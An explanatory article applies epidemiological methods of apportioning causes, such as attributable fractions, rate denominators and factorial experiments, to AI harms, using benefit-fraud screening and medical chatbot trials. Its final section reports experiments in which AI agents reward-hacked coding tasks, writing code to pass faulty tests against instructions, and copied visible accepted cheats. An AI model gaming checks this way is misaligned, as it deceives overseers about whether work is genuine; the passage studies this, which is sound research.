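# Apportioning responsibility for AI harms among model, training data, deployer and institution

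## What is divided, and among whom

Apportioning responsibility for a harm means working out how much each of several factors contributed to it. Epidemiologists, who study how diseases arise in populations, have long faced this problem because most diseases have many causes. Smoking, asbestos, diet and inherited susceptibility may all have contributed to the same cancer. Harms that involve artificial intelligence (AI) tend to have many causes too. When a system flags an honest benefit claim as fraud, or ranks a sick patient too low for treatment, the software is seldom the only cause. A company trained it on data that somebody had gathered for another purpose, an organisation decided how to act on its output, and both worked within rules and budgets that others had largely set.

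Four candidates for responsibility come up repeatedly in cases of AI harm. The model is the trained program that turns information into an output, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. The training data are the records it learned from. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. The institution consists of the rules, incentives, staffing and oversight within which everyone acts. Of the four, only the deployer is an organisation that can answer a summons. Another organisation, the developer, trains the model, usually chooses the training data, and releases or sells the model.

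A British case from 2025 shows how such layers interact, although it involved matching government records and no trained model. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). It began using Home Office flight data to find families who might no longer live in the country. The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry page, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, notes that HMRC at first suspended payments immediately, without notifying people. The travel data were wrong for many families, and Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports that the full scheme dropped an early check against payroll tax records after a successful pilot. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut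 child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), reporting the auditors' findings, links that removal to a lack of experienced staff. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* records that HMRC suspended 23,794 claims and by April 2026 had confirmed 59 per cent of them, about 14,000, as eligible. It would be hard to attribute those suspensions to a single fault.

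The European Union's AI Act makes distinctions close to these four. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and input data as data from which a running system produces its output. The British travel records were input data, so a fault in them is part of how HMRC used its system. A provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority.

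Under these definitions, one organisation can be both provider and deployer. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an agency that builds a screening model and runs it on its own claimants holds both roles. If the agency commissions the model from a contractor and runs it in its own name, the agency is still the legal provider, although the contractor trained the model and is its developer in the ordinary sense. The Act also recognises a "downstream provider", which builds a model, possibly its own, into a further system. *Recital 83* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that an operator may act "in more than one role at the same time" and must then meet the obligations of every role. A causal analysis likewise has to start from separate choices, such as how to train a model and whether to check its output, and only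 then add up what each company contributed.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" can express several claims, and a share in causing the harm supports only one of them. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

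Causal responsibility means that a party A was a cause of an outcome O. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to A's position, and mostly concerns what A ought to bring about or prevent in the future. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction for O. Moral responsibility has two grades. A is the author of O if A helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. An author of O also deserves blame if they fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

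On this account, liability and blame both require causation, but causation alone is not enough for either. People still easily infer blame or liability from causation. Porter and colleagues cite a 2022 document in which NHS England told investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They think investigators can keep using the word, and keep learning from causal analysis, if they remember that liability and blame have other conditions too. Porter and colleagues do not make past causation a condition of role-responsibility. This is important for regulation because a legislature can place a duty on whoever is able to prevent a harm, including a body that caused none of the earlier harms.

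Which actors can be responsible also depends on the sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues allow three kinds of actor: an AI system, an individual human and an institution, meaning an organisation such as a company or a regulator, not the rules and pressures around it. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. It cannot be liable, since no legal system treats it as a person, and they hold that it cannot be to blame, since it cannot choose to act differently. So a finding that the model accounts for most of a harm does not settle whether any person or company is liable or to blame. That depends on further questions, including who trained the model, what they knew and what duty they had.

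O needs to be specified just as carefully. Porter and colleagues distinguish the outputs of an AI system from the decisions of people and organisations, and both from the consequences that follow. These are easy to confuse in practice. A developer may be the main cause of a wrong fraud score but only one of several causes of a stopped payment, because the score leads to a stopped payment only if somebody has made a rule that it should.

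They count a factor as causally responsible if it was a cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. The test they suggest, from legal theory, is whether the factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. They do not weigh causes against one another, though they point to several rival measures in the philosophical literature. Epidemiologists use nearly the same test and have based a method of measurement on it.

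### Component causes

Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, trace the epidemiological version to Kenneth Rothman, who introduced it in 1976 and illustrated it with an electric light. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, retell the example with five factors: a bulb, a wire to the bulb, a switch in the "on" position, a grid and a source of power. The room stays dark if any one of them is missing, so each is a full cause of the light, and Wensink and colleagues conclude that the system contains "500% causality".

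*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which, other conditions being fixed, the case would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of such conditions, with none unnecessary, that inevitably produces the disease. Each member of the set is a component cause. The bulb is a component cause of the light, and all five factors together are a sufficient cause.

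Most people would mention the switch if asked why a light came on. Rothman and Greenland attribute this to timing, because the switch acts last and the light follows at once, while people forget the wiring once it is in place. Accounts of AI accidents similarly tend to focus on whoever acted last. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. According to Porter and colleagues, the driver was negligent and was one of several causes.

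The components of a sufficient cause can act at different times and be of different kinds. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury damages a person's balance, and many years later that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same sufficient cause. Training data can contribute to a harm in the same way, through decisions that officials recorded long before anyone thought of building a model. Pearce and Vandenbroucke add that a cause may be a lasting state as well as an event. A staff shortage is a state and stopping a payment is an event, but we can ask what would have happened without either one.

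If a single payment was stopped only because a score was inflated and a check was missing, the harm cannot be divided between the two, because each was a full cause. Wensink and colleagues reject the idea of a "most causative cause". But the same kind of harm usually has several sufficient causes. For example, an official can wrongly stop a payment through a typing error, without any model being involved. Removing one component therefore prevents some harms and leaves others, and the number prevented differs from one component to the next. Epidemiologists divide this count of harms across a population.

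The count depends on both the factor and its surroundings. Phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that can cause intellectual disability, requires both a genetic mutation and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine. Pearce and Vandenbroucke point out that nearly everyone eats such a diet, so genes explain virtually all the differences between people who develop the disorder and people who do not. Wensink and colleagues imagine a planet where everybody carries the mutation and only some eat the amino acid. Diet would explain all the differences there, although the biology would be the same. On Earth, the treatment is a change of diet, even though diet explains almost none of the variation. A factor's measured strength alone is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene.

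### The benefits example

An invented case lets us put numbers on this. A public agency screens benefit claims for fraud with a model that gives each claim a score. The harm is stopping a payment to a claimant who was entitled to it. This set-up is close to current practice. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that identifies claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

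The invented agency can have two flaws. The model flaw is that the model scores one group of claimants too high. A claim is exposed to this flaw if it comes from that group and the flawed model scores it. The deployment flaw is that the agency stops payment on a high score without a human check. Each flaw can be present or absent, so there are four possible situations.

| Situation of the claim | Payments wrongly stopped per 1,000 claims |
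|---|---|
| Neither flaw | 1 |
| Model flaw only | 3 |
| Deployment flaw only | 2 |
| Both flaws | 10 |

The single harm in the top row comes from ordinary mistakes unrelated to either flaw. When scores run high but an official reviews each case, the official catches most of the errors, and the figure is 3. When scores are sound but nobody checks them, it is 2. When scores run high and payments stop without review, it is 10. These figures are causal by stipulation, meaning they describe what would happen to the same claims in each situation. No real agency can observe this directly.

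The table mentions only the model and the deployer because their flaws directly affect a claim. The training data and the institution can cause those flaws. The model's scores for that group may be high because past investigators looked harder at the group and so recorded more fraud there, and the agency may have dropped its checks because it had too few staff to make them.

### Measuring a cause's contribution

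Risk, in epidemiology, is the number of people or cases that suffer a harm divided by the number that could have suffered it, over a stated period. The risk with the model flaw alone is 3 in 1,000, or 0.003. (The AI Act uses the word more broadly, for the probability of a harm combined with its severity.)

The relative risk (RR) is the risk among those exposed to a factor divided by the risk among those not exposed. With human checks in place, the model flaw raises the risk from 1 to 3 per 1,000, for a relative risk of 3. Without checks, it raises the risk from 2 to 10, for a relative risk of 5. The flaw inflates the scores equally in both settings, but it does more damage without checks because a missing check completes a sufficient cause, just as an ordinary diet completes the cause of phenylketonuria.

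The attributable fraction is the share of harms among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure. Its formula takes one step. Write R for the risk without the exposure. The risk with it is RR × R, the excess is RR × R − R, and the excess as a share of the whole is

(RR − 1) / RR.

The fraction is zero at a relative risk of 1 and one half at a relative risk of 2, and it approaches 100 per cent, without reaching it, as the relative risk grows. For the model flaw, it is 2/3 (67 per cent) where officials check the scores and 4/5 (80 per cent) where they do not. Among claims exposed to both flaws, the fraction for the deployment flaw is 7/10 (70 per cent). Since some payments were stopped only because both flaws were present, the fractions for the two flaws can sum to more than 100 per cent.

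The attributable fraction is a net figure. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, sorts people by what would happen to them with and without an exposure. "Doomed" people suffer the outcome either way and "immune" people never do; "causal" people suffer it only if exposed, and "preventive" people only if not exposed. On the simplest reading of the model flaw under human checks, one claimant in 1,000 is doomed, two are causal and the rest are immune. But suppose that an inflated score once led an official to read a file closely and correct an unrelated mistake, which saved that payment. Then the flaw might have caused all three losses, and the fraction would still be 67 per cent, because the loss it prevented would offset one that it caused. The simplest reading therefore depends on the assumption, called monotonicity, that a factor never protects anyone.

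A flaw may be very harmful to the claims it touches and touch hardly any. The population attributable fraction allows for this. It is the share of all harms in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure, and the usual formula, due to the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, is

p × (RR − 1) / RR,

where p is the share of harmed cases that had the exposure. If p is 0.3 and the relative risk is 3, the result is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20 per cent.

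This figure follows from the agency's claims. Of 8,000 claims, all with a human check, 1,000 are exposed to the model flaw. The exposed claims produce 3 wrongly stopped payments, at 3 per 1,000, and the other 7,000 produce 7, at 1 per 1,000. Exposed claims therefore account for 3 of the 10 harms, so p is 0.3. Correcting the model would reduce the harms among exposed claims from 3 to 1 and the total from 10 to 8, a drop of 20 per cent.

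Here, 30 per cent of harmed cases have the exposure, but only one in eight claims in the population does. These two shares are easy to confuse. A different formula, by Morton Levin, uses the population share, q: q(RR − 1) / (1 + q(RR − 1)). With q at 0.125, it also gives 20 per cent. Using 0.3 by mistake would give 37.5 per cent, nearly double.

Even with the right inputs, Levin's formula can give the wrong answer if exposed people differ from others in some other way that affects the risk. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical population in which high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5. People with high blood pressure make up 45 per cent of the population but 60 per cent of the cases. They are also less active, and inactivity itself raises the risk. Miettinen's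 formula gives the true figure of 20 per cent (0.6 × 1/3), while Levin's gives 18.4 per cent. The gap is small here but grows as the groups become less alike. A benefits agency should expect such a gap, because a group whose scores run too high may well differ from other claimants in how often its payments are wrong for unrelated reasons.

Ferguson and colleagues show that when the relative risk varies across the population, Miettinen's formula requires the relative risk among the exposed. At the agency, the relative risk is 3 with a human check and 5 without. If 1,000 exposed claims get a check and another 1,000 do not, they produce 3 and 10 wrongly stopped payments, 13 in all. With a sound model, the same claims would produce 1 and 2, or 3 in all. The relative risk among the exposed is therefore 13/3, or about 4.3, and the model flaw accounts for 10 of the 13 harms, or 77 per cent. Changing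 how many of those claims get a check would change that percentage, even if the model stayed the same.

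## Stating the harm, the population and the comparison

Every percentage in the benefits example depends on choices built into its table. The harm is a wrongly stopped payment, the unit is a claim, and the comparison is with the same agency without one of its flaws. Another analyst could make other reasonable choices about the same events and get very different shares.

### Which event, over what period

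If we counted inflated scores instead of stopped payments, the attributable fraction for the missing human check among claims exposed to both flaws would fall from 70 per cent to zero, because the check comes after the score. If the harm were missed rent, the time the agency takes to correct a mistake would also be a cause, and the table leaves that out. When the harm is defined as a later event in the chain, more parties can have contributed to it.

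Later events are also harder to observe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. The ratings covered whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs and whether there were signs that it had, such as the user acting on a false belief. Severe potential for distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations and signs of actual distortion in 0.048 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think the lower figure is probably too low, since a misled user may never come back to mention it. For privacy reasons, they could analyse only single conversations, not what people did afterwards.

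The period over which harms are counted matters because a cause can bring forward a harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the model leads the agency to wrongly stop a payment in March that an official would otherwise have wrongly stopped in October. The model has added one harm over the first six months of the year but none over the whole year.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest settling such matters before counting anything. Their template has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity that exposes the subject to harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The agency might ask what share of entitled claimants whose claims the model scores have a payment wrongly stopped each year. The answer is a rate, and an attributable fraction also needs a second rate to compare it with.

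### Harm per what?

A count of harms means little unless we know how many chances there were for harm to occur. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports and cannot separate these explanations by themselves, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues.

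Self-driving cars are the main exception, because American regulators require crash reports and there are usable estimates of the distance driven. Mengesha and colleagues report 537 incidents of injury or property damage in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles even though the number of incidents nearly doubled.

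They find a similar pattern for chatbots, on weaker evidence. The risk event is a conversation in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these failures rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent.

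These totals may be much too high. The failure rates come from tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The fall in the rate is more believable, because it holds as long as the tests overstate failures about equally in both years. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues give only 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

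A rate can change several times over depending on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates are 0.15 per cent of users and 0.03 per cent of messages. The user rates are higher because one worrying message is enough to count a user for the week, while the message rates include all of that user's ordinary messages in the denominator. Both kinds of rate count signs of difficulty whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

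In health care, Santoro considers three possible denominators:

- **Model output:** every score or flag that the system produces, even if no clinician sees it. One hospital stay can generate hundreds.
- **AI-assisted decision:** every case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it.
- **Patient encounter:** every clinical encounter in which an AI system is active, however small its part.

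He argues that each implies "a different theory of where responsibility lies", but he does not spell the theories out. On a natural reading, a rate per output points to the model and its developer. A rate per decision also points to the clinician and how the hospital has staff use the output. A rate per encounter points to the hospital's choice to run AI across its services at all.

In the benefits example, the choice of population can determine whether the AI system appears more or less harmful than staff working without AI. Suppose that, for every 1,000 claims on the agency's books, those staff would have time to assess only 200 and would wrongly stop 6 payments. The AI system, with both flaws, assesses all 1,000 and wrongly stops 10. It does more harm per claim on the books, 10 against 6 per 1,000, but much less per claim assessed, because the staff rate is 6 in 200, or 30 per 1,000.

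Both rates are correct. The rate per assessment takes the number of assessments as given and measures their quality. The rate per claim also reflects the agency's decision to assess five times as many people. To measure the effect of introducing the system, we need the rate per claim, because the extra assessments are part of that effect. The safest unit is one whose number would be the same with or without the AI system. Switching between two such units, such as from claims to claimants with one claim each, multiplies both risks by the same factor, so the relative risk and the attributable fraction don't change.

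### Who counts as exposed

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure comes from systems that shape a person's surroundings whether or not that person uses AI, such as an algorithm that ranks a news feed or a system that decides an insurance claim. In a survey they cite, 57 per cent of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43 per cent cannot serve as an unexposed group, because many of them will have had ambient exposure.

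All the exposure in the benefits example is ambient. Claimants never open the software, and the only users are officials, so "harm per user" would divide the harm to claimants by the number of officials. Claimants also cannot protect themselves by using AI more carefully. Parikh and colleagues therefore see regulation as the remedy for ambient exposure, and education and behaviour change as the remedy for personal exposure. They accept that the two kinds of exposure overlap. Someone who scrolls through health advice, for example, has chosen to read it but has not chosen how an algorithm ranks it.

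A broad definition of exposure can inflate the share of harm attributed to it. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the extreme example of treating age over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer. A researcher could then report an attributable fraction of 100 per cent and learn nothing about the causes of the disease. Saracci and Vineis (2007), in *Disease proportions attributable to environment*, show the effect with World Health Organization figures. "Environment" accounts for 23.3 per cent of deaths worldwide when defined as eight broad classes of factor, while pollutants alone account for 6.2 per cent.

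"AI" is at least as broad a term as "environment". A harm attributed to AI might be due to a model, to the decision to automate or to an entire fraud-control programme. Saracci and Vineis add that how causes are grouped affects who has to act. Classifying smoking as personal behaviour puts the burden on smokers, while classifying it as an environmental factor draws attention to the conditions around them. Similarly, if an official approves whatever the model suggests, an investigator could record this as the official's error or as a weakness in how the agency deploys the model.

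Parikh and colleagues describe four causal roles for AI, all of which could occur at the agency. AI is the exposure when we ask what inflated scores do to claimants. It is a mediator when it passes on the effect of an earlier cause, for example if past heavy scrutiny of one group affects today's claimants through the scores. It is an effect modifier when it changes the size of another cause's effect. For example, dropping the human check adds 1 wrongly stopped payment per 1,000 claims when scores are sound and 7 when they are inflated. It is a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison, if the agency uses the scores to choose which claims get a human check, because checked and unchecked claims would already differ in risk.

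The same model can have several of these roles, depending on the question. When it is a mediator, many of the harms in its share also count toward the share of the earlier cause. Parikh and colleagues treat the mediator and modifier roles as hypotheses that still lack direct evidence.

They also argue that AI violates the stable unit treatment value assumption, which most comparisons of exposed and unexposed people rely on. The assumption is that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome, and that the exposure is the same for everyone who has it.

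AI can break the requirement about other people. For instance, one user's activity can change what an algorithm shows to that user's friends. At the agency, suppose that inflated scores overwork the officials who check claims, so that wrongly stopped payments among all other claimants rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000. Of 16,000 claims, the 2,000 exposed to the model flaw produce 6 wrongly stopped payments and the other 14,000 produce 21, making 27 in total. Comparing the two groups gives a relative risk of 2 and a population attributable fraction of 6/27 × 1/2, or 11 per cent. But a sound model would have led to 16 wrongly stopped payments, so the flaw accounts for 11 of the 27, or 41 per cent. The usual comparison leaves out most of this harm because the flaw also raised the rate in the unexposed group.

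Chatbot use does not meet the requirement of a uniform exposure, because chatbots adapt to each user and companies keep replacing the models. From OpenAI's tests, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's rate of undesired replies in self-harm conversations was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December. A single figure for the effect of "using ChatGPT" in 2025 would average over very different products.

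### Compared with what?

With both flaws, the agency wrongly stops 10 payments per 1,000 claims. Staff without AI would wrongly stop 6, so compared with them, the AI system adds 4 harms, or 40 per cent of those that occur under it. A repaired system, with sound scores and a human check, would wrongly stop 1, so compared with that system, the two flaws account for 9 of the 10 harms. A raw incident count would include all 10 as AI harms, as if the agency would otherwise make no mistakes.

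The decision whether to use AI at all should rest on a comparison with the staff who would really do the work, with their usual workload and error rate. A comparison with a repaired system shows how much harm the flaws caused, or how much the developer and the deployer could have prevented while keeping the system. The 90 per cent figure does not justify going back to staff, because the repaired system would do less harm than they would. A good result against staff does not excuse the flaws either. If staff would have wrongly stopped 12 payments, the AI system would appear to reduce harm, but 9 of its 10 harms would still be due to flaws that somebody could have fixed.

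The 40 per cent is also a net figure. Monotonicity is hard to defend here, because people and software make different mistakes. If the 10 claimants harmed under the AI system include all 6 whom staff would have harmed, the system has harmed 4 people who would otherwise have been safe. If the groups do not overlap, it has harmed 10 such people and spared 6 others, which is also a net increase of 4.

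A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how the answer can depend on the comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied judges deciding whether to require cash bail from arrested people or release them without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. An error meant requiring cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without a deposit, or releasing someone without a deposit who then got into trouble.

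Judges who saw the recommendation had about the same error rate as judges who did not. They agreed with it only 5.6 percentage points more often, so it could do only limited good or harm. The recommendation alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who did not need it. A critic of risk scores could cite the results for the score alone, and a defender could cite the results for judges who saw it. Dane County used the score only as advice to judges, so its effect there is the difference between judges with and without it.

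### Naming the intervention

Even a clear comparison with "no AI" or "no flaw" doesn't specify how the AI or the flaw would be removed. Levine argues that until someone specifies this, an attributable fraction has no clear meaning as the share of harm that could be prevented. Reading it that way means assuming that the risk among exposed people falls immediately and permanently to the level among unexposed people, while nothing else changes. If no intervention could do that, she concludes, the preventable share is meaningless.

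Her example is obesity. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would reduce it, and so would widespread liposuction or a famine. These would have very different effects on the death rate, and an attributable fraction for obesity does not necessarily measure any of those effects.

"The model" is just as ambiguous at the agency. Starting from 10 wrongly stopped payments per 1,000 claims, the possible interventions give these results:

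| Intervention | Payments wrongly stopped per 1,000 claims | Share of harm prevented | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the model | 6 | 40% | Staff assess claims as they did without AI |
| Retrain the model | 2 | 80% | The new scores are sound, and payments still stop without a check |
| Add human review | 3 | 70% | Officials catch most of the errors |
| Retrain and add review | 1 | 90% | Both of the repairs work fully |

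The share of the harm due to the model is therefore 40 per cent if the remedy is to remove it and 80 per cent if the remedy is to retrain it. Removing the model prevents less harm than retraining it because staff make mistakes in its place. The share also depends on the starting point. At an agency that already has human review, the level of harm is 3, and removing the model would double it to 6.

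Each row also holds only if nothing else changes. If the agency removes the model but lacks the staff to replace it, it may use a crude rule instead, or assess fewer claims and miss more fraud, and this measure of harm does not count missed fraud. Retraining on the same investigation records could reproduce the inflated scores. Reviewers with too little time may approve almost everything the model suggests, and taking them from other work may cause mistakes there. The share of harm that a real, imperfect intervention would prevent (the avoidable fraction) is therefore likely to be smaller than the figure in the table.

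Levine argues that anyone who presents an attributable fraction as a thought experiment about causes, when nobody knows how to remove the exposure, should explain its purpose, because no test could show it to be wrong. She wants epidemiologists to go beyond calculating the fraction and consider the likely effects of specific interventions. Saracci and Vineis similarly warn against using these shares to rank causes for prevention, because we cannot tell from a share whether removing a cause is technically, economically or ethically possible.

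Her demand is easier to meet for software than for obesity. A developer can run last year's claims through a corrected model and see which scores change, so "retrain the model" is a fairly definite intervention on the scores. It is a less definite intervention on stopped payments at an agency with human review, because officials who learn that the scores have improved may check them less carefully.

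## Finding evidence that separates the causes

The benefits example began with four known risks. A real agency that runs a flawed model without human checks can observe only the risk with both flaws. To divide the harm, somebody has to estimate the other three from an experiment or from data on other places and times.

### The ideal experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. The agency would randomly assign each claim to the flawed model or a sound one and, separately, to a human check or none. Random assignment makes the four groups alike apart from chance, so the rate in each group estimates one row of the table.

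The agency needs all four groups because it cannot work out the rate with both flaws from the other three rates. Suppose it left out the group with both flaws and found rates of 1 per 1,000 with neither flaw, 3 with only the model flaw and 2 with only the missing check. The model flaw adds 2 and the missing check adds 1, so adding the effects predicts a rate of 4 with both flaws. The model flaw triples the rate and the missing check doubles it, so multiplying the effects predicts 6. Both predictions are below the true rate of 10.

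Such an experiment would need many claims because the harms are rare. With 1,000 claims in each of the four groups, the expected numbers of harms are 1, 3, 2 and 10, and chance could easily reverse the order of the first three. With 10,000 claims in each group, the expected numbers are 10, 30, 20 and 100. Assigning claims one by one would also miss any effect that overworking officials in one group has on claimants in the others. Assigning whole offices to groups would capture that effect but require many offices.

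It would also be unethical for an agency to stop people's payments using a model it knows to be faulty. Rerunning old claims would avoid this, but officials may review them differently when nobody's payment depends on the result. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show why the model was flawed or why the check was missing. To test those causes, the experiment would have to include training data and staffing as separate factors, and each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of groups.

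### Medical chatbots and their users

Research on medical advice comes closest to this ideal. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three groups each used a different language model. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each group gave 600 responses.

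Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well on the course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in at most about 48 per cent of cases. Because assignment was random, we can attribute the difference in naming conditions to giving people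 these chatbots instead of their usual sources.

The gap between the performance of the models alone (94.9 per cent on average) and that of people using them is harder to attribute. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost before the model named a relevant condition, and another 34 between that suggestion and the participant's answer. Even the second loss isn't necessarily the users' fault.

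However, users and models both contributed to each loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants then often overlooked correct suggestions, but they had to find them among wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent were correct.

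Separating the user's effect from the interface's would require varying one while keeping the other fixed. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model acting as the patient, which named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases. The same chatbots can therefore do much better with a different conversation partner. This does not show that the real participants were at fault, because another model's messages may be easier for a chatbot to process. The simulated results also hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. The trial had no group with a redesigned interface, so it provides no estimate of how much of the gap a better one would close.

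All three models are now more than two years old. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) used a somewhat newer one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and varied the interface. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a symptom checker. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if its first five diagnoses included the one the user's clinician had given. By this measure, the interviewing versions were about 28 per cent more accurate on average.

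Since every version ran on the same model, that difference comes from the design of the conversation. It suggests that a developer or deployer could have prevented some of the losses that look like user error in the earlier trial. But the accuracy figures cover only the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis. Breda and colleagues also scored the list of diagnoses, not what people did after reading it.

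In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models under the same two conditions of use. They described a severe asthma attack to each model 25 times in each of two answer formats. When GPT-5.2 had to reply with one of four letters, it chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, a failure rate of 84 per cent. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in both formats. Changing either the model or the format would have removed every failure, so each has an attributable fraction of 100 per cent.

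Fraile Navarro and colleagues got different results when they tried 16 variants of an asthma case from an earlier study, keeping that study's wording and requiring the models to answer with a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 7. Across 60 cases and six models, rewriting the cases as ordinary patient messages and allowing free answers lowered accuracy from 81.8 to 78.7 per cent. The four risks in a factorial experiment apply only to the cases it tested, and here a change of wording was enough to reverse which model seemed to be at fault. No patients took part, so these results measure bad advice rather than harm.

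### Changing the setting around AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the tests. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

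Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work, and whether the system had labelled that work as accepted. In a real organisation, these would be the deployer's choices. One experiment crossed three OpenAI models with the number of accepted cheats on view, using 78 agents for each combination. From its results we can calculate the effect of seeing one accepted cheat:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat on view | Cheated with one on view | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
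|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 2.2 | 54% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 9.6 | 90% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 3.4 | 71% |

The setting had a large effect on all three models. The fraction of cheating attributable to it was smallest for gpt-5.6-luna, the model that cheated most, because it often cheated without seeing an example. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when shown an accepted cheat. So the same deployment choice accounted for most of the cheating by some models and had no effect on another.

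A higher figure comes from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That gives a relative risk of 22 and an attributable fraction of 21/22, or 95 per cent. But Vaid did not randomly assign agents to have a cheating neighbour. Each network had one planted cheater, and the other cheating neighbours emerged during the experiment.

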